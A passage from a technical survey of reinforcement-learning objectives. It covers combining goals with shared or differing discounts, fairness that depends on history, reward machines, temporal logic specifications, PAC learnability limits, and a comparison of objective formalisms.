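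Training in a simulator solves the problem of resets, because the agent can get trapped thousands of times without harm. In an unfamiliar building, the agent then has to judge from appearances whether it could get trapped, for instance by recognizing a door with no handle on the far side. How well the method works would depend on how reliably the agent's estimates carry over to new buildings. Skalse and Abate have not implemented the method.

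## Combining several goals or several people's goals

The can-collecting robot's operator may want it to collect cans and avoid damage, or two people who share the robot may want different things from it. A designer can write a per-step reward for each goal, but then needs a rule for ranking policies that serve one goal well and another badly. A single per-step reward can express only some of these rules.

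### With one discount, only a weighted sum works

Suppose all the goals share the same constant discount. Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate covers every rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on the separate goals. If any single per-step reward reproduces the rule's ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The proof, like Abel and colleagues' algorithm, relies on expected return being linear in a policy's discounted visits to states and actions. Two policies with the same return on every goal must rank equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k functions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

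To see what this excludes, suppose the robot can help either Ana or Ben at each step, and whoever it helps gets a reward of 1. If it helps Ana with probability p at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, Ana's expected return is 10p and Ben's is 10(1 − p). Any weighted sum of these returns is linear in p.

One rule is to maximize the return of whoever gets the least. The best policy is then p = 0.5, which gives each person 5, but a straight line can't peak in the middle. Another rule is to meet a threshold, such as a return of at least 4 for Ana. Then p = 0.4 and p = 1 are equally good, and p = 0.3 is worse. A straight line with the same height at 0.4 and 1 is flat everywhere, so it can't be lower at 0.3.

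A per-step reward can't express strict priority for the same reason it can't express a hard budget. However large the penalty for breaking a rule, a policy that breaks it rarely enough can still rank above one that never does. Suppose a robot can wait, search slowly and collect one can per step, or search fast and collect three cans while doing one unit of damage. The operator puts avoiding damage first and counts cans only to break ties. With a reward of 1 per can and a penalty of 1,000 per unit of damage, a robot that searches fast once every 2,000 steps and slowly the rest of the time averages about 0.5 per step. A robot that always waits averages 0, but the operator prefers it because it does no damage. If the robot could use only stationary, deterministic policies, there would be finitely many of them, and a large enough penalty would rank them all correctly.

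Skalse and Abate prove that all three rules fail in general. They prove the same for maximizing one return while requiring a minimum for another, which is how an expected budget works. The exceptions are cases where the rule hardly matters, such as when the same goal is always the worst served or no policy crosses a threshold.

Skalse and Abate offer the intuition that, under the worst-served rule, the best choice may depend on how much each person has received so far. That is true if the rule applies to each run separately. But their version compares expected returns, and a robot that tosses a coin on every step achieves the best possible result without memory. Adding memory to the state doesn't make this version expressible, because Theorem 1 applies equally to the larger state.

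### Harsanyi's theorem

Theorem 1 resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of a group and of each of its members satisfy the vNM axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the robot's case, the outcomes are trajectories and each goal's return corresponds to one member's utility.

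Skalse and Abate explain that Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and applies the indifference condition to every lottery over them. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, there can be infinitely many trajectories, and the only available lotteries are those that some policy produces in the given environment. Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under these conditions, so Theorem 1 needs its own proof, which relies on the linear structure of per-step returns.

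Neither theorem determines the weights, or even requires them to be positive. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### When the discounts differ

People and goals may also differ in how much they discount the future. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these totals:

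| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the procrastinator faces the same choice with the same numbers, and so plays again. The procrastinator therefore always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

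The best plan requires different actions on different days although the state never changes, so it isn't stationary. A stationary policy that plays with probability p totals 3 − 2p, so the best it can do is 3.00. Feinberg and Shwartz had already shown in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) that with several discounts, every stationary policy, even a randomized one, may fall short of the optimum by at least some fixed amount. A per-step reward on the original state always has a stationary optimal policy, so it fails here even in the optimality sense.

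Pitis generalizes the example with four axioms:

- **vNM:** each person's preferences, and the agent's combined preferences, satisfy the vNM axioms.
- **Dynamic consistency:** if two plans begin with the same action, taking that action doesn't change how they compare.
- **Pareto indifference:** if every person is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- **Technical conditions:** the method works for any preferences that satisfy the first two axioms, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

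The third axiom concerns only indifference, so the agent can still oppose a sociopath's preferences. Pitis proves that no combined preference satisfies all four axioms if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof compares two plans that begin with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between the plans for two people, measured after that action. If their discounts are 0.9 and 0.5, the differences before the action are 0.9D₁ and 0.5D₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent must use the same weights before and after the action. If the agent's own discount is γ, consistency then requires

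0.9w₁D₁ + 0.5w₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

When the second person is indifferent between the plans, D₂ is 0 and γ has to be 0.9. When the first person is indifferent, γ has to be 0.5. Letting the discount vary by step doesn't help, because both conditions apply to the same step.

### Keeping the plan or resetting the weights

The contradiction disappears if the weights can change. Pitis proves that the agent remains consistent if it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount after every step. If two people each start with a weight of 1 and have discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights after five steps are 0.59 and 0.03, a ratio of about 19 to 1. If the agent instead resets the weights to equal at each step, it will abandon its own plan, as the procrastinator does. To keep to the plan, it has to remember how the weights have changed.

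To fix this, Pitis adds one number per objective to the state. Each number starts at 1, and on every step the agent multiplies it by the ratio of the objective's discount to the agent's own. If the agent's discount is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play falls to 0.56 after a day. The reward for play therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.28, below the 0.3 for work, so the agent plays once and then works.

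If the discounts are constant, the weights depend only on how much time has passed, so a single step counter can replace all the extra numbers. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, use such a counter to turn problems with several discounts into ordinary ones with a single discount. The separate numbers are useful when discounts depend on the states visited and actions taken.

Economists have debated whether a group can plan consistently. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective dynamic choice*, prove that if people discount at different rates, every Pareto efficient method of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the result. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this result assumes the group ranks future plans the same way at every date. Without that assumption, a group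 can be consistent, and the weights it gives its members must change over time exactly as Pitis's do. Millner and Heal add that these changing weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, measured from the start.

The impatient person might still object to having only 5% of the total weight after five steps, even though they care as much as ever about what happens next. Pitis also argues against strict consistency over long periods, because it lets the first period's preferences determine everything that follows. As a compromise, he proposes moving the weights at each step partway back to their starting values, or to updated values if preferences have changed.

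He tests this in a version of the example in which the procrastinator's tastes shift over ten days towards occasional play. An agent that keeps 90% of the old weighting at each step plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, only slightly less than the 3.2 for playing once and then working forever. The plan of an agent that keeps none of the old weighting is worth 2.635.

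### Fairness that depends on past allocations

Weights that change with time still don't depend on what each person has received. Suppose a parent has one doughnut a day for two children, for ten days. Tossing a coin every day gives each child five doughnuts on average, but an exactly equal split happens only about a quarter of the time. Tossing a coin once and giving the winner all ten also gives each child five on average. A parent who wants the children to end up with equal shares has to consider who got the earlier doughnuts.

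*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines fairness in terms of the history. One function measures how well each person has done so far, and another combines these measurements into a fairness score. The designer also has to choose when to assess fairness. For example, a programme could deliver 20,000 vaccine doses a month to one country for two months and then to a second country for two months, or 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country receives 40,000 doses either way, but only the second schedule keeps their totals equal at every monthly check.

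If the state includes a record of past allocations, the fairness score after each step can serve as an ordinary per-step reward. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track each person's status if and only if the status takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can calculate it from the history. Who got the last doughnut meets both conditions, but the total each child has received doesn't, because it can grow without limit. If the run has a fixed length, though, the total can take only finitely many values.

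The FairQCM algorithm learns more from each experience by calculating what would have happened if its memory had held a different record. If a child who has had three doughnuts gets another, the algorithm can also work out the effect of giving one to a child who has had seven. In a simulated shop with five customers and 100 steps, it achieved higher fairness scores than an agent that stored the same totals but didn't make these extra calculations. It also beat the other learning methods in a lending simulation that measured fairness by the difference in the number of loans to two groups.

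Long runs make such records harder to use. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, trained an agent to distribute two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently valued the items more. With full totals in the state, the agent learned fair policies for runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent without memory. Agents that shrank the totals slightly on every step still learned fair policies, and a rate of 1% worked well for both fairness measures. If each item is worth at most 1, a total that shrinks by 1% per step never exceeds 100, while a full total can reach 10,000.

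The experiment is good evidence against giving a learning algorithm raw totals over long runs, but weaker evidence against remembering everything, because the agent could instead store only how far each recipient is ahead of the worst-off one. These gaps stay small as long as the allocation is roughly equal. Alamdari and colleagues used this kind of memory, but Kumar and Yeoh's comparison didn't include it.

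Forgetting also changes the objective. At a rate of 1% per step, an allocation made 69 steps ago counts half as much as one made now. The designer may want this. For example, if a newcomer joins after someone else has been the only recipient for ten steps, an agent with full memory may favour the newcomer until their totals are equal, even though the first person deprived no one.

### One utility from the outset

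A defender of per-step reward can reply that the designer should decide at the start how much of one goal is worth how much of another. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the taxi put safety strictly first, it would never leave the airport, because every trip involves some risk. Anyone who sends it out has accepted a trade-off between safety and the other goals, and a weighted sum makes that trade-off explicit.

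Bowling and colleagues add that using several rewards allows a designer to express more, but only by violating at least one of their five axioms. For the worst-served rule, that axiom is independence. Helping only Ana and helping only Ben are equally bad under this rule, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be equally bad too. The rule instead ranks the toss higher, because it gives each person an expected return of 5. The other approaches give up different axioms:

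| Approach | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Continuity |
| Worst-served person or thresholds, based on expected returns | Independence |
| Equal shares within each run | Temporal indifference, unless the state records past allocations |
| Different discounts, with weights reset at each step | Dynamic consistency |
| Different discounts, with changing weights | Temporal indifference, unless the state records the weights |
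| One compromise discount for everyone | Pareto indifference |

With a shared discount, a single weighted utility satisfies all of these axioms. However, the axioms do not require fairness. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, the agent is indifferent between sharing its help equally and giving all of it to Ana.

When the discounts differ, the case for a single per-step reward depends on whose goals they are. The taxi's designer can reasonably choose one discount for safety, punctuality and energy use, but can't choose how patient Ana is. With a discount of 0.9, she is indifferent between a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 on the next step. If neither option affects Ben, Pareto indifference requires the agent to be indifferent too, but an agent with a compromise discount of 0.7 would prefer the immediate reward. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an objectively correct time preference,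 which would justify overruling Ana, but leaves the question open.

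## The case for keeping per-step reward and adding memory

In many of the examples so far, per-step reward failed only because the state left something out. The grid agent's state omitted the direction of its first move, the risk-taker's omitted the remaining budget, and the parent's omitted who got the earlier doughnuts. Supporters of state augmentation conclude that if a reward depends on the past, the designer should add the relevant part of the past to the state, which need not be limited to what the sensors provide. The Bellman equation then holds again, and the standard algorithms work.

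### Remembering everything

The way Bowling and colleagues divide a trajectory utility into per-step rewards shows how far this can go. Each reward is the change in the utility u when the step t follows the history h:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is h with t added at the end. Without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the complete trajectory, apart from a constant. For the robot that should collect cans on one floor and paper on the other, the reward is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second if it collects the other material. If the state is the entire history, then h is part of the latest transition and the reward is Markov, even for preferences that violate temporal indifference over the original steps.

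Per-step reward with added memory covers every objective that gives each trajectory a utility. It doesn't cover a variance penalty, which compares different runs, or an instruction to stay able to go back, which depends on what the agent could have done.

This approach requires the agent to remember its entire past. Even if the agent can store that much, it learns very slowly. No history occurs twice in the same run, so an agent that stores a separate value for each history has almost no repeated experience to learn from.

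The argument is also too broad, because if the state may contain the whole past, every reward that depends on the past is Markov and the term excludes nothing. The claim worth defending is the narrower one that a small memory is enough for most of the objectives people care about.

### Keeping only the relevant past

A method for finding a small memory is older than the reward hypothesis. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* that a robot's movements are usually easy to describe with a Markov state, but its rewards often aren't. For instance, a robot should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. The state needs extra variables to record this history, and choosing a small set by hand takes considerable cleverness, so they wrote an algorithm to do it.

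The designer describes each behaviour with a formula about the past and attaches a reward to it. The formulas can use "previously" (one step before), "once", "always so far" and "since". For each formula, the algorithm works out which conditions must have held one step earlier for the formula to be true now. It repeats this for each new condition until it finds no more. Each state then gets a label that records which of these conditions hold.

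Suppose P and Q are the only facts about the world, which gives four states, and the agent gets a reward whenever Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The state must always record whether P was true one step ago, because the next reward may depend on it. If Q is true now, the state must also record whether P was true two steps ago, because that decides the current reward. The two original states without Q therefore need two versions each and the two with Q need four each, for a total of 12 states.

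Bacchus and colleagues prove that every policy in the enlarged problem has the same expected return as the matching history-dependent policy in the original problem. The enlarged problem therefore preserves the ranking of all these policies, not only which one is optimal.

The memory a reward needs depends on its formula. "P has been true at some point" takes one extra bit, however long the run. "P was true n steps ago" requires storing the last n values of P, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about a million when n is 20. Bacchus and colleagues note that this growth is sometimes unavoidable, because the best policy can depend on telling all of those combinations apart.

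### A machine for a key and a door

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let the designer write the memory down directly. A reward machine, which they first proposed in 2018, has five parts:

- **U**, a finite set of machine states
- **u₀**, the state in which the machine starts
- **F**, a set of terminal states, which end the task
- **δᵤ**, a function that gives the next machine state for each current machine state and set of events
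- **δᵣ**, a function that gives the reward.

In the simple version, δᵣ assigns a number to each combination of machine state and set of events. In the full version, it assigns each machine state its own per-step reward function. A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that occur on each transition.

For the instruction "fetch the key, then open the door, and never enter the restricted room before asking", the relevant events are picking up the key, asking, trying the door and entering the restricted room. The machine has to store whether the agent has the key and whether it has asked, so it needs four states besides the terminal ones. The table gives its transitions, and any reward not listed is 0.

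| Machine state | Picks up the key | Asks | Tries the door | Enters the restricted room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Move to "key only" | Move to "asked only" | No change | End, reward −1 |
| Key only | No change | Move to "key and asked" | End, reward +1 | End, reward −1 |
| Asked only | Move to "key and asked" | No change | No change | No change |
| Key and asked | No change | No change | End, reward +1 | No change |

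Suppose an agent tries the door, picks up the key, asks, walks through the restricted room and tries the door again. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the state is only the agent's position, the two attempts at the door are the same transition with different rewards. If the building has 100 positions, pairing each one with each of the four machine states gives 400 states, and the reward is Markov over those.

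Writing the table also exposes decisions that the English sentence leaves open. This machine lets the agent skip asking if it never enters the restricted room. The designer still has to decide what happens if the agent asks at the moment it enters.

The title of Abel, Barreto and colleagues' *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022) describes the remaining difficulty, which is that the reward depends on the past while the agent's policy uses only the present. The agent has to see the machine's state as well as receive the right rewards, or the door's reward will seem random. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) identifies this flaw in an earlier system, RMLGym, which hid its monitor's state from the agent. Agents that could see the state learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

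### Learning from steps the agent didn't take

Any standard algorithm can learn over the 400 combined states, but it would treat "at the door without the key" and "at the door with the key" as unrelated. After each real step, the algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues instead uses the table to calculate the reward and next machine state for each of the four machine states, and it learns from all four. An agent that tries the door without the key therefore also learns that trying it with the key gives a reward of 1. The fairness algorithm FairQCM uses the same idea.

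With a table of values, this method still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A faster alternative trains a separate skill for each transition of the machine, but it can settle on a worse policy. For example, if the agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office, the coffee-fetching skill takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if using a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

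### Stating the rule and leaving the machine to software

A reward machine is procedural, since the designer specifies each change of memory. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is declarative. The designer specifies which runs are acceptable, and software builds the automaton. LTL comes from the verification of computer systems and adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X for "at the next step", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". The key-and-door instruction becomes

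F(key ∧ F door) ∧ ((¬room U ask) ∨ G ¬room).

The first part requires the agent to pick up the key and later open the door. The rest requires it to stay out of the restricted room until it asks, or permanently if it never asks.

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) explain in *DeepDFA* that software can translate any such formula about finite runs into a finite automaton. The automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, but it is often quite small in practice. LTL over finite runs is less expressive than finite automata. For example, no LTL formula can require an even number of visits to the base, which a two-state automaton can track. A formula is also either true or false of a run, whereas a reward machine can give one success a higher reward than another.

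### Tasks that outgrow a finite machine

A finite automaton can count only up to a limit fixed in advance. Donnelly and colleagues replace the automaton with a specification in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which can store values. One of their specifications requires an agent that has moved north to move the same distance south next. A finite automaton would need a separate state for every possible distance, so it would need infinitely many states if there were no maximum distance.

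Retracing a route is harder, because the agent needs the whole sequence of moves in reverse order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can change only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent finds treasure in a maze and has to return the way it came. The machine puts each outward move on the stack and removes it when the agent reverses that move.

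A stack that holds up to 20 moves in four directions has about 1.5 trillion possible contents. But the agent needs to see only the top move to choose its next one, which leaves five possibilities, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for checking when a partial view of the stack is as good as a full one. They compare the stack with a machine that has two or more counters, which can in principle carry out any computation. But the agent has to see all the counters, and for tasks like retracing a route, the number of counter values grows exponentially with the length of the route.

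These results strengthen the case for adding memory. Calculating a reward can require much more memory than an agent needs to act well, and only the memory the agent needs makes learning harder.

### What the designer has to supply

The method depends on someone choosing the right events, on a detector that recognizes them, and on a rule for updating the memory. A simulator's state shows when the agent enters the restricted room, but a robot has to detect this from camera images.

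Memory makes detection errors more harmful. With an ordinary per-step reward, one misread image makes the reward wrong for one step. In the key-and-door machine, if the detector wrongly reports once that the agent has asked, the agent is permitted to enter the restricted room for the rest of the run. False reports of entry also add up. If the detector makes one every 1,000 steps on average, an agent that goes 1,000 steps without asking has a 63% chance of being wrongly marked as failing. Researchers are still working on noise, for example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

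An agent can learn some of these parts. Umili and colleagues assume the designer knows the rule but has no detector, and they use the rule to train a neural network to recognize the events. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the detector and the automaton together. Their system records the agent's runs, trains both parts to predict the rewards, and then adds the automaton's state to the agent's observations.

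Dewidar and Umili tested the new system on navigation tasks, with five runs per task, against agents with a recurrent neural network, a general-purpose form of learned memory. The system generally earned more reward, especially on tasks with items to avoid. Whether it had 5 or 30 automaton states made little difference. However, they gave it the correct number of event types, five, which a designer may not know in an unfamiliar environment.

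Noisy rewards cause trouble for methods that infer a reward machine from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task in which an agent sells ore at fluctuating prices. A method designed for exact rewards may add more and more machine states to account for random differences, or may find no machine that fits. Corazza and colleagues instead let each transition produce a range of rewards. Their method requires a known limit on the noise, and it fails if the noise can hide a real difference between two average rewards.

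Sometimes no amount of data is enough to distinguish two models. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records can't show whether lateness persists into the next period, because the planner never sends anything then. They prove that if two models give the same probabilities to everything a recorded policy could produce, the data never change the odds between them. The result concerns environments whose observations depend on the past, and these observations can include the reward.

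They also provide an algorithm that compares two models and, if the recorded policy can distinguish them, finds the shortest experiment that does so. It agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. In three of their four test environments, the recorded policy violated an assumption that earlier guarantees depend on. Each time, adding an experiment chosen by the algorithm fixed the problem.

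The same thing can happen with the key and the door. If every recorded agent asked before entering the restricted room, the records fit a machine with that rule and a machine without it equally well. To find out which machine is right, an agent would have to enter without asking, which the operator wants to prevent. A designer who already knows a safety rule should therefore write it into the machine, since a learner may have no harmless way to discover it.

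### How quickly the state grows

Each separate thing an agent has to remember multiplies the number of states. If it has to track three budgets with 100 possible levels each, the number of states grows by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, so the building with 100 positions has 100 million states. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has asked each of 20 people for permission, also multiply the number of states by about a million.

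Some combinations may never occur, and learning from hypothetical steps applies each experience to many memory states. A neural network can also take the three budgets as extra inputs, as Sauté RL does with one, instead of using a table of a million entries. But an objective that added memory makes expressible may still be impractical to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the standard convergence guarantee no longer holds when a deep neural network replaces the table. The designer then has to rely on the network treating a budget of 41 much like a budget of 42, which is reasonable for most budgets but not for a code that unlocks a door.

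### Objectives without a deadline

For some logical objectives, the right memory still isn't enough to guarantee learning. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the agent's policy must be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples needed can depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

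*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective meets this standard if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. For example, "stay upright for 100 steps" meets the standard, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall over" don't.

Their proof compares two environments. In each, an agent has two buttons. On every press, one button takes the agent to a goal with probability p, the other takes it to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which button is which. Pressing the right button forever is certain to reach the goal, and pressing the wrong one forever is certain to end in the trap. Until something happens, however, the agent can only guess. It is still guessing after N presses with probability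 (1 − p)ᴺ, and half of all guesses are wrong, so the agent needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

Reaching 90% confidence takes at least 16 presses when p is 0.1 and at least 1,609 when p is 0.001. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of presses is enough in every environment.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms in this environment, using five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best one. This proportion rose from 0 to 1 for every value of p as the sample size grew. The number of samples needed to reach 90% increased steeply as p fell, so a designer who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

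The agent always knows whether it has reached the goal, so lack of memory does not cause this failure. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proves a similar result and extends it to maximizing the long-run average of an ordinary per-step reward, so the failure is not limited to objectives written in logic.

Discounted reward has PAC guarantees, but only because late successes count for less. Suppose reaching the goal has a reward of 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.001. The right button then has an expected return of about 0.09 and the wrong one has 0. Both are within 0.1 of the best, so an agent that guesses meets a PAC guarantee with that tolerance, even though the wrong button is a complete failure for an operator who wants the robot to reach the goal eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues,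 2026) cites a proof that no general translation of "eventually reach" objectives into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality. This limits the advice to add memory and keep the standard algorithms, because the discounted ones may be solving a different problem.

Extra knowledge of the environment restores the guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes algorithms that must be given either the set of possible transitions or the smallest probability of any of them. For example, if the designer knows that p is at least 0.001, the agent can press the buttons for only a limited time without learning anything.

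Another response is to require only that the agent eventually find the best policy. In 2021 it was unknown whether any algorithm could do this for every LTL objective, but Palasamudram and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with the first one. In round k, their own algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it collects enough data to keep both the error and the chance of failure below 1/2ᵏ if that assumption is right. If the true minimum is 0.001, the assumption is right from round 10 onwards. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is exactly optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues develop the method for "eventually reach" objectives. Other LTL objectives can be reduced to these by adding an automaton's state to the environment's.

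Optimal policies appeared quickly in their benchmark tests, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached the decisive round, so an operator doesn't know when the agent is ready to use. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that earlier LTL methods that guarantee an optimal policy need too much data, and that it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the guarantee depends.

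The simplest solution is a deadline. "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" meets the PAC standard, although the state must then include a clock, which can multiply the number of possible states by 1,000. Many objectives that per-step reward handles badly already have a deadline. A daily risk budget, for example, only needs to last until the end of the day.

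## The case that scoring each trajectory is not enough

Even a perfect memory records only the current run, and some objectives concern how often something happens across possible runs. An operator might want an outcome to happen in at least half of runs and not care how much more often it happens. No single run shows whether the agent meets this standard. Subramani and colleagues use such a threshold to show that some objectives can't be expressed even by a trajectory utility, which can assign any number to each trajectory.

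### A probability of at least one half

In their environment the agent makes one choice, between A and B, so there are only two trajectories. The objective accepts every policy that chooses A with a probability of at least ½, rejects the others, and has no further preferences. Suppose a utility u expresses it. Always choosing A is better than always choosing B, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). But a fair coin toss is exactly as good as always choosing A, so

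u(A) = ½u(A) + ½u(B),

which means that u(A) equals u(B). Recording more about the run can't remove this contradiction, because u could already depend on everything in it.

The objective violates the independence axiom. It treats always choosing A and tossing a coin between A and B as equally good. Suppose that half the time, something forces the agent to take B whatever its policy. The probability of A falls to ½ under the first policy and ¼ under the second, so only the first is still acceptable, but independence requires the two to remain equally good.

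The failure is harmless if the operator wants nothing else, because a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B makes the agent choose A every time, which the operator accepts. It matters if the operator has another goal that favors B. Suppose B scores 1 point higher than A on that goal, so that the best acceptable policy is the coin toss. With a bonus for A above 1, the agent always chooses A, and with a bonus below 1, it always chooses B. A bonus of exactly 1 makes all policies equally good.

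### A limit on average cost

Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with a limit on an expected total. An agent chooses L or R twice, so there are four possible histories. To illustrate, suppose L earns a reward of 5 on the first step and 3 on the second and does one unit of damage each time, while R earns no reward and does no damage. The operator wants the highest average total reward that keeps average total damage at or below 1.

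| History | Pay | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 8 | 2 |
| LR | 5 | 1 |
| RL | 3 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 0 |

The operator prefers an even chance of RL or RR to a certain LL, because LL exceeds the limit. Suppose each option is now mixed equally with RR. On average, the first option then pays 0.75 and does 0.25 units of damage, while the second pays 4 and does exactly 1 unit, which is within the limit. The operator now prefers the second option, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

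Continuity fails too. The operator prefers LR to RL and RL to LL, so continuity requires some mixture of LR and LL to be exactly as good as RL. But LR already uses the whole budget, so any chance of LL puts the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than RL. With no chance of LL, the mixture is just LR, which is better than RL. Bowling and colleagues use different histories here and make a slip, since RR has to be within the limit in their independence example but over it in their continuity example. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because the four histories above violate both axioms.

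A trajectory utility can still make the best policy optimal here. If the designer subtracts 4 for each unit of damage, LR scores 1, LL and RR score 0, and RL scores −1, so the agent chooses LR. But the utility ranks RL, which is within the limit, below LL, which exceeds it.

The two-floor rule and a logarithmic utility violate only temporal indifference. Both judge each run separately, so adding memory is enough to handle them. But a limit on average damage rules out LL by itself and allows a coin toss between LL and RR. Whether LL is acceptable then depends on what would have happened in other runs, which a memory of this run can't record.

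A variance penalty also belongs with the average limit, although Bowling and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to temporal indifference. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, a certain return of 1 beats a certain return of 0. But a coin toss between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so it ranks below a certain 0, which violates independence.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

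If a trajectory utility is not enough, a designer has many alternatives. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, which they call formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. For every ordered pair of formalisms, they prove whether the first can express the second.

Nine of the 17 formalisms form three groups of three, and those within each group are equally expressive. The first group consists of trajectory utilities, arbitrary functions of the return and arbitrary functions of several returns. A function of the return can express any trajectory utility because the rewards can be chosen to give every trajectory a different return. For example, if nine actions have rewards of 0 to 8 and the discount is 0.1, a return of 3.14… means that the agent first took the actions with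 rewards 3, 1 and 4. The function can then map each return to the utility of its trajectory. In practice, a computer stores only about 16 digits of the return, which is enough to identify only about 16 actions.

The second group scores the whole distribution of trajectories. One way is to average the return over runs and then apply a function to that average, instead of applying the function to each run's return before averaging. Subramani and colleagues show that this can express rules like the two-floor one. Let the reward be +1 for cans on the first floor or paper on the second, and −1 otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, the two acceptable policies have expected returns of 10 and −10, and the two unacceptable ones have 0.53 and −0.53. Taking the absolute value gives both acceptable policies a score of 10 and both unacceptable ones a score of 0.53.

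However, a robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose which acceptable policy to follow has an expected return of 0, so it scores 0 even though every run obeys the rule. If the designer takes the absolute value of each run's return before averaging, this robot scores 10. The order of the two operations determines whether the objective evaluates individual runs or their distribution.

The second group is as expressive as Subramani and colleagues describe only if the function can take a separate expected return for every possible transition. For a building with 100 positions and four actions, that would require up to 40,000 reward functions. The third group ranks distributions directly instead of giving them numbers, so it can give one goal strict priority over another, which a single number can't always represent.

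Five of the remaining formalisms each express some policy ordering that the other four can't. Each also has its own blind spot:

| Formalism | Ranks policies by | Example of what it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run | A preference between policies that differ only early on |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies when nothing is left to chance |
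| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with memory | A sudden jump in value after a tiny change in policy |
| Regularized reward | Expected discounted reward, minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities in each state | The two-floor rule |
| Function of expected return | Any function of the expected discounted return | "Take each of three actions at some point" |

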